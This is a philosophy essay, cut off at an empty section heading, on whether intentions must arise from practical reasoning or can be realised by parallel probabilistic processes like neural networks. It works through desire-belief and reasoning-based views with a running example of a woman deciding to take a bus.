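# Must intentions come from practical reasoning, or can parallel probabilistic processes realise them?

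## What an intention is, and two ways one might arise

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, now or later, rather than merely wanting to do it. Suppose Ana hears at breakfast that her brother is in hospital across town. She wants to see him, she believes that the number 14 bus stops at the hospital, and by lunchtime she is settled on taking the 14 after work. Most philosophers of action now think that this last state is more than the wish and the belief together, but they disagree about where it has to come from.

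Ana could have settled on going in two ways. In the first, she thinks it through: I want to see him, visiting ends at eight, the 14 gets there by six, so I'll take the 14. Philosophers call this practical reasoning, meaning reasoning whose conclusion is an intention or an action instead of a belief. Because Ana could state each step, it is also explicit reasoning. In the second, her worry, her tiredness, the rain, her memory of the last visit and her dislike of driving all influence her at once, to different degrees, until she finds that she is going, without any such train of thought. On another morning just like it, she might have ended up telephoning him instead. This would be a parallel probabilistic process, in which many units weigh several options at once and each outcome is at most probable beforehand. Can such a process give Ana a real intention, or only something that resembles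 one?

### Belief, desire and intention

Ana also wants to go home and lie down. She can reasonably want both, but she can't reasonably be settled on doing both in the same hour. Michael Bratman, who developed the planning theory of intention, treats this ruling out of competing options as part of what he calls commitment.

Between lunch and half past five, Ana does nothing about the bus. Her intention during those hours is distal, an intention for the future. When the 14 pulls up and she steps on, she has a proximal intention, an intention to act now. Donald Davidson, whose work shaped the modern debate, at first denied that "the intention with which" someone acts refers to a state. He took the phrase to redescribe the action in terms of a desire and a belief. He changed his mind because of cases like Ana's afternoon, which he later called pure intending, where there is no action yet to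 redescribe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), most philosophers followed him and now treat intending as a mental state. A minority, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, reply that Ana is already on her way, in the sense in which people say on Monday "I'm visiting the zoo on Thursday".

Philosophers also disagree about whether "distal" and "proximal" intentions are two kinds of state. On an influential view, distal intentions are for planning actions and proximal ones are for performing them. Brozzo (2021) rejects that division in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*. Either way, the labels are still useful for indicating timing.

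A belief should match the world, while an intention should make the world match it. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. If Ana believes that the number 14 bus stops at the hospital and it doesn't, she ought to drop the belief. If she intends to catch the bus and misses it, she ought to do something about it, such as wait for the next one. The standard example comes from Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective alters his list and the shopper alters the contents of the basket.

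It is a good picture, but it has proved hard to turn into a definition. Grano (2026), in *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, reports an old complaint by the linguist Donka Farkas that direction of fit must be stated more precisely before anyone can use it. He also reports a repair by Friederike Moltmann, who looks at the words people apply to each attitude. A belief is correct just when it is true, but people do not call an intention correct because it came true. They speak of carrying it out. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, oppose using direction of fit to explain the difference between belief and desire. Even if these objections can be met, direction of fit separates Ana's intention from her beliefs but not from her wish, because desires and intentions have the same direction of fit.

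### Role and realisation

The description so far leaves out what Ana's intention physically consists of. Functionalists do this on purpose, because they hold that what makes a state a pain, a belief or an intention is its functional role: what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) offers an admittedly simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, if no stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. A physical or computational state realises a mental state when it fills that mental state's role. The activity of certain nerve fibres might realise pain in humans, and some state of silicon might realise it in a Martian.

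Functionalists allow that the Martian could have mental states because they find the rival view chauvinistic. That view identifies each type of mental state with a type of neural state, which seems to imply that no creature with a brain unlike ours could be in pain, however closely its behaviour and inner organisation resembled our own.

A state that plays the role of an intention, roughly speaking, arises in someone with wants and beliefs, prompts a search for means (when does the 14 leave?), keeps out plans that clash with it, and brings about the act when the time comes. It also leads the person to adjust after setbacks, so if the company cancels the 14, Ana looks for another bus. Ward (2026) calls states that shape what a system does "directives", and argues that treating them as representations helps to explain how a system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions. One can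 test for this without knowing what the system is made of.

David Lewis gave functionalists a more exact way to say this. He takes a theory of how beliefs, desires and intentions work, and replaces each mental word with a variable. The theory then has the form "there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that *x* and *y* together tend to produce *z*, and *z* tends to produce such-and-such behaviour". It contains no mental words and no reference to neurons. Ana has an intention if one of her states fills the role of *z*. Because the method defines all the states together, a state can fill the intention role only if other states in the same system fill the roles of belief and desire.

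Functionalism also allows for chance. Hilary Putnam's early functionalism modelled the mind on a machine with a table of instructions that specifies the next state and output for each combination of current state and input. Putnam preferred a version in which the table gives only the probability of each next state and output. Most functionalists have since moved to definitions like Lewis's because each state in Putnam's table is a state of the whole system, not because the table uses probabilities.

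Ana's second morning may not yield an intention as good as the first, because a role includes typical causes. If coming out of practical reasoning is part of the role of intention, a state with some other origin fills the role badly or not at all. But "typically" allows exceptions, since a pain that arises without any injury is still a pain. Functionalists can therefore take either side, depending on how much of the role they think lies in the way an intention forms and how much in what it does afterwards.

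### Three readings of the requirement

Someone who insists that intentions must come from practical reasoning may mean any of three things:

- **(a)** An episode of explicit reasoning must come first.
- **(b)** A desire and a belief must cause the intention in the right way.
- **(c)** The intention must only make sense in the light of the agent's beliefs and desires.

Ana's second morning fails (a), and many ordinary actions seem to fail it too. People wave an arm intentionally without planning to, and it is hard to find any reasoning that led to the wave. Speech supplies harder cases. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, such as one that settles which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. Yet they allow that a speaker may have such an intention without being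 able to articulate it. A defender of (a) must either deny that these are intentions or say that the person reasoned without being aware of it.

The second reply depends on what reasoning is, and philosophers disagree widely about that, as Millière and Buckner (2026) show in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. On Paul Boghossian's demanding account, a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to justify it. Critics find this over-intellectual, since it excludes much of what animals do and much of what people do unconsciously. Some of them require only that transitions follow a general procedure, one that works the same way whatever the subject matter, as a rule of logic does. Ana might be reasoning in this weaker sense on her second morning. But defending the requirement this way means giving up (a), because Ana would no longer need to be able to state the steps.

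Reading (b) keeps the causes but doesn't require the episode. It closely resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, on which something is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is there because of a problem known as causal deviance. For example, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, but the intention makes him nervous, and the nerves make him shake. His intention causes the shaking, but he doesn't shake intentionally.

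The same thing can go wrong one step earlier, where intentions form. Suppose that Ana's wish to see her brother and her belief about the 14 upset her so much that she gets a headache, and because of the headache she decides to take the 14 straight home, which is also on its route. The wish and the belief have caused her intention to take the 14, but she isn't taking it in order to see him. Philosophers don't agree on what the right way of causing an intention is. Some think the problem is hopeless, and others look for an answer in forms of guidance that also occur outside intentional action. On reading (b), the causes can work one after another or all together, but the system must have a desire and a belief that do the causing, and this is the difficult requirement for a network.

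Reading (c) sets no condition on how an intention arose. Ana's intention passes if taking the 14 is an intelligible thing to be settled on for someone with her wishes and her view of the bus routes. This suits non-causal theorists of action, who think that explaining an action by reasons reveals its goal without citing a cause. Most philosophers side with Davidson against them, on the ground that a person can have a good reason for doing something, do it, and still not have done it for that reason. Interpretationists accept (c) for a different reason. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in sufficiently complex ways that such states best explain, and that its inner make-up is not directly relevant. Functionalists can also accept (c) and add requirements about what the state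 goes on to do. Reading (c) does seem to need some addition, because on its own it would pass a stray whim to board the 14 that suited Ana's wishes only by luck.

### From scores to a single outcome

The second story about Ana is vague about mechanism, but artificial neural networks provide one that people can write down. A network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the answer on. With signals of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A training procedure sets the weights by making small adjustments over millions or billions of examples to reduce the network's errors.

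Such a network usually uses distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents a content and each unit also helps to represent other contents. For example, three units might represent the bus with the pattern (1, 1, 0) and the train with (0, 1, 1). The middle unit is active in both patterns, so an observer who looked only at that unit could not tell which of the two the network was representing.

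To get from activity to one outcome, engineers commonly have the final layer compute a score for each option and then apply the softmax rule. For options with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the probability of option *i* is

*p*ᵢ = *e*^(*s*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*s*₁) + … + *e*^(*s*ₙ)), where *e* is about 2.718.

Say the options are the bus, a telephone call and going home.

| Option | Score *s* | *e*^*s* | Probability |
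|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Telephone | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Go home | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

Every option keeps some probability, however small. Only the gaps between scores matter, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result. Each extra point makes an option about 2.7 times as probable. Engineers can make the probabilities more or less even by first dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the bus's probability rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.51.

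Softmax always turns the same scores into the same probabilities. Chance enters with sampling, which means drawing one option at random according to those probabilities. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the bus if the number is below 0.67, the telephone if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and home otherwise. Each draw yields exactly one option, and about one time in three it isn't the option with the highest score. A designer could remove the randomness by having the system always pick the option with the highest score, and the system would be just as parallel. So objecting to the randomness is different from objecting to the lack of reasoning steps.

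A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, repeats this routine for each piece of text it produces. Its options are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given "The cat sat on the", the model converts each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each list using the tokens before it. The model then uses the final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "mat" and "aardvark". The program selects one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's weights come from training to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, then further training on sample conversations and people's rankings of answers.

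Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from this that such a model only predicts tokens, because the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. The outline doesn't show that the model intends anything, either. Each draw selects only one token, so an intention to answer in French, for example, would have to lie in whatever keeps giving French tokens higher scores over hundreds of draws. Iwan Williams has surveyed the candidates and reports a mixed result.

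### What hangs on the answer

The most direct dispute is about communication. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's output would have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, that models cannot plausibly have the right kind, and that their output is therefore meaningless. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) presents the issue as a puzzle of three propositions that cannot all be true, one of which is that chatbots' utterances have meaning only if chatbots have communicative intentions. Paul Grice's account makes this requirement hard to meet, because a speaker must intend to change the hearer's state of mind by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. The 2026 paper adds that the signal used to train chatbots tracks the pooled preferences of crowd workers, not the attitudes of the person in the conversation. Other philosophers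 loosen the link between meaning and intention. Jessica Pepp, for example, argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on what a name refers to.

Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the fear that AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with humanity's assumes that such systems will have goals and a view of how to reach them. If something prevents this, it becomes less clear what making them safe would involve. They also connect the question to morality. On one important view, being the kind of thing that can be harmed is at least partly a matter of having desires that can go unsatisfied, though consciousness may be necessary as well. Desires would give a system interests that count morally, and intentions would be evidence of those desires to the extent that the two occur together.

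## The view that an intention follows in one step from a desire and a belief

The oldest and shortest account of how Ana settled on the 14 bus is what philosophers call the desire-belief view. She wants to see her brother and believes that the bus will take her to him, and the intention requires only that this desire and belief come together. On some versions the intention comes directly from the desire and the belief, and on others it consists of the two, suitably arranged. Either way, Ana needs very little reasoning, and perhaps none that she would notice.

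### Aristotle's syllogism

A syllogism is an argument in which two premises yield a conclusion. Usually all three are statements, as in "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal." Aristotle thought that action has a similar structure, which philosophers now call the practical syllogism. In *De Motu Animalium*, Chapter 7, he says its premises are "of the good and of the possible" and its conclusion is an action. *Intentions in tension* (Tolvanen, 2019) gives an example from Aristotle's ethics in which the premises are that everything sweet ought to be tasted and that a particular thing is sweet, and the conclusion is the act of tasting it.

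Aristotle did not think that people run through such premises every time they act. He says they skip the obvious ones, so someone who accepts that walking is good for man does not dwell on the fact that he is a man. In his best-known example, appetite supplies the desire for a drink, the senses or the imagination supply "this is drink", and "straightway I drink". Active desire here takes the place of inquiry, which is why people act quickly when they do not reflect. Aristotle also wanted to explain more than human deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) describes *On the Motion of Animals* as a general theory of how animals move themselves. The treatise covers animals such as dogs, which presumably act without going through premises, and it compares animals' movements to those of automatic puppets that a tiny movement sets going.

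### Reasons that are also causes

Davidson revived the idea in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, held that a person's reasons make sense of an action without causing it. Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of actions, but argued that they also cause them.

For Davidson, the primary reason for an action consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, duties, tastes and passing fancies. They need not amount to approval, since a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. A primary reason also explains an action only under some descriptions. Davidson imagines flipping a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without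 his knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

The desire and belief justify the action in the sense that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it. Davidson admits that this is a "somewhat anaemic" kind of justification (the paint drinker has it too). He wanted causation as well, because a person can have a reason for an action but do it for a different reason. A man might want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, yet exercise only because his doctor's receptionist is attractive and uses the same gym. Something must distinguish this case from one in which he exercises because he wants to lose weight, and Davidson could find no good candidate except causation.

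One objection was that desires are lasting states, whereas causes are events. Davidson replied that people often cite states as causes, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect, and that there is usually a triggering event too. When a driver has wanted all morning to arrive safely, noticing his turn triggers his signalling. Another objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson answered that if a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody should expect a law linking page-5 events to page-13 events. The relevant law uses other concepts, and for reasons and actions those may be neurological, chemical or physical. So a complete account of Ana's neurons would not show that her wish and her belief had no effect.

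### The single step

Davidson's simplest case, from an essay of 1969, is a person who wants to know the time, realises that a look at his watch will tell him, and looks. Ana's case has the same form:

1. Any act of mine that gets me to my brother this evening is desirable.
2. Taking the 14 after work will get me to my brother this evening.
3. So taking the 14 after work is desirable.

The conclusion follows from the premises by applying one rule to one case: if everything that is *G* is *D*, and this is *G*, then this is *D*. The first premise expresses Ana's desire as a judgement of value. "Ana wants to see her brother" would not work as a premise, because it only describes her and implies nothing about what is worth doing. Aristotle's version replaces line 3 with the act of taking the bus, while the desire-belief view of intention replaces it with Ana's being settled on taking the bus.

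Davidson treats the syllogism as part of the analysis of acting for a reason, not as a record of what the agent thought. In the later paper "Intending", he allows that a cook can add sage to a stew in order to improve it without having reasoned about it, as long as he has attitudes from which he could have reasoned to adding it. A defender of this view therefore cannot insist that explicit reasoning must come first.

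The 1963 paper deals with actions, but Ana isn't acting during the afternoon. Luca Ferrero points out in his chapter *Intention* that, on this early account, the desire and belief might start a causal chain with a delayed result, but they do nothing to guide the agent in the meantime. To account for Ana's afternoon, a defender has to identify her intention with some of her desires and beliefs. It isn't enough to show that desires and beliefs are always present when people intend things, since opponents agree with that. According to Tolvanen, a successful reduction must account for human action using the concepts of desire and belief instead of the concept of intention.

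### Sinhababu's conditions

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, attempts this. On his account a person intends that some state of affairs φ come about if, for some behaviour *B* and some situation *S*:

1. She desires that φ.
2. She believes that *S* will obtain, and that her doing *B* in *S* would make φ more likely.
3. If she believed that *S* had arrived, the desire and the belief would, without further practical reasoning, produce motivational force that causes her to start doing *B*.

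For Ana, φ is that she sees her brother tonight, *S* is the number 14 bus pulling up after work, and *B* is getting on. At three in the afternoon she meets all the conditions while doing nothing about the bus. Sinhababu identifies her intention with the desire and treats the rest as the background a desire needs in order to be an intention. He doesn't mind if others call the desire and its background together the intention. Ana also intends the steps in between, such as reaching the hospital, because she desires each as a means.

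The agent need only believe that the action makes φ *more likely*, so people can intend things that they expect to fail at. A basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line as time runs out knows that such shots rarely go in, but he still intends to score, and his teammates would be furious to learn that he didn't. The belief can also be vague, as when a student fervently intends to do something about global poverty someday but has no idea what. If Ana only half expects the 14 to run, and so doesn't quite believe that *S* will obtain, she has a conditional intention.

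The third condition matters most. Among other things, it rules out cases in which someone has a desire and a relevant belief but hasn't connected them. Ana might want all morning to see her brother, and know the 14's route well because she takes it home, without realising that the route is relevant to seeing him. Davidson had raised this difficulty against a law of action proposed by Paul Churchland. According to that law, roughly, people do whatever they believe is the best way to get what they want, if they are able to and nothing they want more stands in the way. Davidson objected that people may fail to put the want and the belief together, just as they fail to draw conclusions that their beliefs entail.

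Sinhababu calls the joining of desire and belief a step of practical reasoning, so even this minimal view includes some reasoning. The step may consist only of someone noticing a connection. Following Hume, Sinhababu says that desire prompts this step by directing attention to whatever might bring about what is desired. A man may know everything he needs to work out how to enter his house without a key, but work it out only when he is locked out and wants to get in.

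The third condition also rules out pairs that lose. Ana wants an early night and believes that going straight home would get her one, but if this pair is too weak to move her when the time comes, she does not intend to go home. (Sinhababu speaks of "starting" an action so that a paralysed person who tries to move can still have an intention.)

### From one pair to many

To say which pair wins, Sinhababu needs desires and beliefs that come in degrees. He defines motivational force as the strength of a desire multiplied by the rise in the probability that the action will satisfy it:

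force = strength × (probability with the action − probability without it).

This is close to how decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, calculates expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* also places much of Davidson's early work in decision theory. Suppose Ana has three desires: to see her brother (strength 10), to find out how he is (strength 5) and to have an early night (strength 6). If she does none of the things she is considering, her chance of seeing him is 0, of hearing how he is 0.1 (someone might ring), and of an early night 0.5. Taking the bus would change these to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Telephoning would raise only the chance of news, to 0.9, and going home would raise only the chance of an early night, also to 0.9. Assume, for simplicity, that the forces bearing on each option add up.

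| Desire | Take the bus | Telephone | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| See her brother | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find out how he is | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 | 0 |
| Get an early night | 6 × −0.4 = −2.4 | 0 | 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Total | 9.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The bus has the highest total, despite its effect on her evening. Now suppose she hears that the 14 is running so late that taking it would give her a 0.1 chance of seeing him and a 0.2 chance of getting news. The bus's total becomes 1.0 + 0.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, so she telephones.

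It is unclear whether Ana still *derives* her intention from anything. A syllogism like the one for the bus supports going home: any act that gets me an early night is desirable, going home will get me one, so going home is desirable. Ana accepts the premises of both arguments, and both are valid. If "desirable" means that the act is the better one to do, she has proved that taking the bus and going home are each better than the other. Davidson found the same problem in an example from Aquinas, in which reason argues that an act of fornication is unlawful while lust argues that it is pleasant and therefore to be pursued.

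Davidson's remedy comes from reasoning about evidence. A falling barometer makes rain almost certain, and a red sky at night makes it almost certain that there will be no rain. On an evening with both, nobody should conclude from the barometer alone that it will almost certainly rain, only that rain is almost certain given the barometer. Davidson treats reasons the same way. Given her brother, the bus is better, and given her tiredness, home is better. These judgements don't contradict each other, but Ana can't decide what to do from either one alone. She also needs a judgement about how the reasons add up, and Davidson says there is no known general formula for deriving it from the separate parts. He had already conceded in 1963 that the syllogism shows an action as falling under one reason and cannot serve as a model of weighing several.

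The sums in the table are such a formula, if we suppose that all Ana's desires lie on a single scale. But the winning total doesn't follow from any one pair in the way that line 3 followed from lines 1 and 2. Each pair still joins an end to a means, and when Ana's beliefs change, the totals still shift in a sensible direction, as in the late bus example. Calling this a derivation is a stretch if a derivation requires a premise that entails the outcome. Defenders of the desire-belief view probably don't need the word, because they never claimed that Ana works through an argument.

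The order of steps also doesn't matter in the weighted version. Ana's mind would reach the same totals whether it computed the nine entries one at a time or all together, so someone who accepts this view has no reason to object to a process merely because it runs in parallel. Chance is a separate matter, since on Sinhababu's account the strongest force always prevails, though he allows for small fluctuations when two forces are nearly equal. His example is Tanya, who changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times on the way to the bar.

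### The nervous climber

On this view, the desire and belief must cause the action, or the intention, in the right way, and Davidson himself gave an example that shows how hard it is to specify that way. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. The desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they would have justified, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

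Other deviant chains go wrong outside the agent. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at someone he means to kill. He misses, but the shot panics some wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong tried to exclude such cases by requiring events to follow, at least roughly, the route the agent had reasoned out, in which the bullet hits the victim and kills him. But the climber's chain goes wrong inside his head, so Armstrong's requirement doesn't exclude it. Davidson argues that it doesn't help to add a want to loosen his hold between the original desire and belief and the movement, because one would then have to ask how the desire and belief caused that want, and how that want caused the loosening.

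One might say that the desire and belief must have their effect *through a course of practical reasoning*. Davidson considers this wording and despairs of spelling it out. It would also be awkward for the desire-belief view, because its defenders hoped to explain practical reasoning as a desire and a belief causing something, and they would now be using practical reasoning to explain what kind of causation they meant.

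Sinhababu sets the problem aside in a note, saying that it affects every causal theory. He has a point, because in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the climber's story, an *intention* to loosen his grip unnerves him, so a theorist who treats intentions as a separate kind of state faces the same problem one stage later. Alvin Goldman thought that scientists should discover the right way of causing an action, but most defenders of causal theories have since accepted that this is a problem for philosophers.

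Asking what the climber would have done if he had believed something different partly distinguishes acting on a desire and a belief from reacting out of nerves. Suppose he had thought that only cutting the rope would free him. He would have reached for his knife if his desire and belief were working normally, but he would still have loosened his grip if nerves were the cause. One can imagine nerves that follow a person's beliefs just as closely, although it is then less clear that they are only nerves.

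### Having the pair without being settled

Michael Bratman's main objection is that a person can want one thing most and still not have made up his mind. For example, he may most want to go to the Tanner library at noon but still be seriously considering a concert instead. If he *intended* to go to the library, he would be disposed to stop deliberating.

Sinhababu replies that this objection counts against identifying an intention with the strongest desire, which he doesn't do. He requires a desire and a belief that would move the person when the moment came *without further practical reasoning*. If Bratman's library-goer would stop at noon to think about the concert, he doesn't meet the third condition and has no intention yet. If he would simply walk to the library, Sinhababu sees nothing missing from the library-goer's control over his conduct.

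This is a good reply, but it makes the difference between leaning towards an action and being settled on it depend on what *would* happen. Tolvanen defends the account against several older objections but criticises it for relying on a counterfactual condition of this kind. Two people could have the same desires and beliefs at three o'clock, yet only one would intend to take the bus, because the other would pause at the bus stop.

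People mostly don't reconsider their intentions. Michael Ridge, another defender of the desire-belief view, proposed to explain this by adding a desire not to deliberate further unless new information turns up. Sinhababu thinks this would make people watch their own minds for signs of deliberation, when in fact they usually just stop deliberating. He doubts that this stability needs much explaining, since people don't keep reconsidering their beliefs either unless something makes them. In his view, an explanation is needed when people do reconsider.

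Sinhababu gives more attention to consistency, or why someone who intends one thing rarely forms a conflicting intention. He argues that people who intend to do something usually come to believe they will do it, and that this belief prevents conflicting plans. Suppose that Mike has no wish at 8 a.m. to go to the library but believes that a strange new intention will lead him there by noon. He won't seriously plan to be elsewhere at noon, even though he doesn't yet intend to go. His belief about his own future conduct limits his plans as any other belief would. Someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon, for example, can't intend to issue a papal bull then. Inconsistent intentions do occur, as when Tim intends to stay at the cinema from six to eight and to be at a restaurant at seven, but Sinhababu thinks they are about as rare and odd as inconsistent beliefs.

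This explanation depends on people noticing what they are going to do. Kieran Setiya objects that if people knew this by inference, someone might fail to make the inference. Sinhababu again appeals to attention. A philosopher might write a paper while absently kicking the wall in time to music. He knows that he is writing because his desires keep his mind on it, but he may learn about the kicking only when an annoyed colleague thumps back from the next room.

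Finally, Sinhababu argues that intentions get their stability from the desires that make them up. Susie has thought it through and intends to break up with Robert tonight. She already knows exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are, but she changes her mind when she sees them, because seeing or picturing something vividly strengthens the desire for it. A hungry man's intention to eat three pies may fade after the first. By contrast, Sinhababu says, Nancy Pelosi's intention to establish universal health care survived many setbacks because the desire behind it did not depend on her appetite or on what was in front of her. One would expect this variation if intentions consist of desires, and he doubts that Bratman can explain it as easily.

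Critics can accept all these cases and still think the account leaves something out. Susie seems to have let herself down, and a mere change in the strength of her desires doesn't obviously amount to that. Sinhababu says he is explaining what human intentions consist of, not what makes action rational, whereas Bratman's case against the reduction rests largely on the demands that a plan places on the planner. Most philosophers of action side with the critics, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the reductive view is still fairly widespread in ethics and in the philosophy of mind and of psychology.

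### What a network would need

To satisfy this view, a neural network needs one state that pushes its behaviour towards some outcome, with more or less strength, and another that carries an estimate of which actions make that outcome likelier, and the two must together cause what it does. It does not have to recite an argument. As with Davidson's driver, the lasting part of the cause could lie in the network's learned weights, and the triggering event could be the arrival of an input.

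A network's arithmetic alone doesn't show that it has desires and beliefs. Every unit multiplies and adds, much as in the table of Ana's forces, but a product of two numbers is a motivational force only if one number plays the role of a desire and the other the role of a belief. Suppose a network plans journeys and keeps choosing the 14 bus. It may have learned only to choose the 14 whenever it is available. To find out, an engineer could tell it that the 14 no longer stops at the hospital. A network with the goal of reaching the hospital and a separate estimate of how to get there should switch to a bus that does stop there, and switch back if the route is restored. If the engineer can strengthen the goal, the network should be more willing to choose a longer or more expensive journey to reach it. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models contain states that behave like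 this.

A network that samples its actions raises another difficulty for the third condition, that the pair *would* cause the person to act. If taking the bus has a probability of 0.67, then before the draw the pair only *probably* would cause the person to take it. A defender could loosen the condition, but would then have to say how probable the action must be. Alternatively, they could hold that there is no intention until after the draw.

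Failing the conditions would not prove that a network has no intentions, either. Sinhababu claims that a suitably placed desire and belief are enough for an intention and that human intentions consist of them. But he readily accepts that people could build artificial intelligences, along the lines Bratman describes, whose intentions are not composed of beliefs and desires.

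## The view that an intention must be the conclusion of reasoning

On the desire-belief view, Ana can come to intend to take the 14 without thinking anything through. Some philosophers object that she then has no part in forming the intention. A wish and a belief might cause a state in her much as a heavy lunch causes sleepiness, without her deciding anything. Reading (a) gives her a part by requiring explicit reasoning first. She asks herself how to spend the evening, sees that visiting hours and the timetable favour leaving straight after work, and decides to do so because she sees this, which makes the intention her own response to her reasons.

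Aquinas distinguished "human acts", which result from reasoned deliberation, from "acts of man", such as rubbing one's chin absent-mindedly (Ally 2025, *Action, Reason and Will*). Some modern philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, hold that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises it as a reason and this recognition guides her. McAninch (2015) calls this the guidance condition. It is appealing because other people can fairly hold an agent answerable only for what they can attribute to her. Defenders of (a) can say the same about intentions. If Ana tells her brother she is coming and then stays at home, she seems to owe him an explanation only if the plan was her own doing.

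### Reasoning as something a person does

Defenders of (a) need an account on which reasoning is more than one mental state causing another. Broome, in *Responses*, describes a case of mere causing. Someone sees the sun set behind a tree on a hilltop, and this reminds him that a building once stood there. One of his beliefs has caused another, but he hasn't reasoned from the first to the second. What he lacks, according to Broome in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, is a rule. A reasoner operates on the contents of her attitudes and follows a rule to derive a new one. Suppose she intends to attend a conference and learns that she must register in advance. Her reasoning has this form:

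- ⟨I shall attend the conference; intention⟩
- ⟨I shall not attend the conference unless I register in advance; belief⟩
- So: ⟨I shall register in advance; intention⟩

Broome labels each content with its attitude because the attitude affects what a person can derive. Someone who intends to raise money for famine relief may derive an intention to run a sponsored marathon, but someone who merely believes that she will raise the money normally wouldn't.

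The reasoner doesn't have to know the rule, any more than a fluent speaker has to know the rules of grammar. If the rule is bad, she still reasons, but incorrectly. She doesn't have to put anything into words either, but in conscious reasoning, the only kind Broome discusses in that paper, she must be conscious of the contents. His account therefore fits reading (a), which requires Ana to be able to state the steps but sets no requirement on the rule that connects them.

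Broome also holds that following a rule is what makes reasoning an activity. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil answers "1004" when a teacher asks for 1000 + 2. The pupil can't be wrong if he is picking a number at random, but if he is adding, the answer seems right to him and he accepts that it might be wrong and that it would make sense to check. He may understand "add 2" in an odd way, so Broome has to explain what could make the answer wrong by the pupil's own rule. He points out that a person who adds a long column of figures can slip, do the sum again and get a different total. The right answer by that person's rule is the one that would come up most often over repeated attempts, which makes the standard a statistical fact about the reasoner. A process whose results vary from one run to the next could therefore still follow a rule in Broome's sense, provided that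 the system also treats its answers as open to correction.

Paul Boghossian's account of inference is more demanding. *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) sets practical reasoning aside and studies reasoning from beliefs to beliefs. Its "taking condition" says that a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because she does. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) supports this condition with the example of a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he doesn't base it on the first, and nobody could accuse him of inferring badly. Boghossian also observes that a person's digestion can work well or badly without anyone holding her responsible for it. People do hold each other responsible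 for how they reason, so he concludes that reasoning must be a mental action under the thinker's control.

He excludes the visual system, nonhuman animals and machines on these grounds. He says people hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible, not the machine. He acknowledges that this follows from the notion of inference he has chosen to study, and he allows that transitions sensitive to content may account for what people call inference in animals and machines. To argue from this against machine intentions, one would also have to show that an intention must come from inference for which the reasoner is responsible.

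The taking condition is also hard to extend to intentions. Ana would have to take her reasons to support catching the 14, and Broome argues that this taking can't be a belief. Suppose she believes that if she is going to see her brother, and the 14 is the best way there, then she will take the 14. That belief could lead her to predict that she will take it just as well as it could lead her to intend to take it. A belief that rationality requires her to intend to take it would distinguish intending from predicting, but it involves concepts such as rationality and intention, and children work out means to their ends before they have those concepts.

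### The squirrel house

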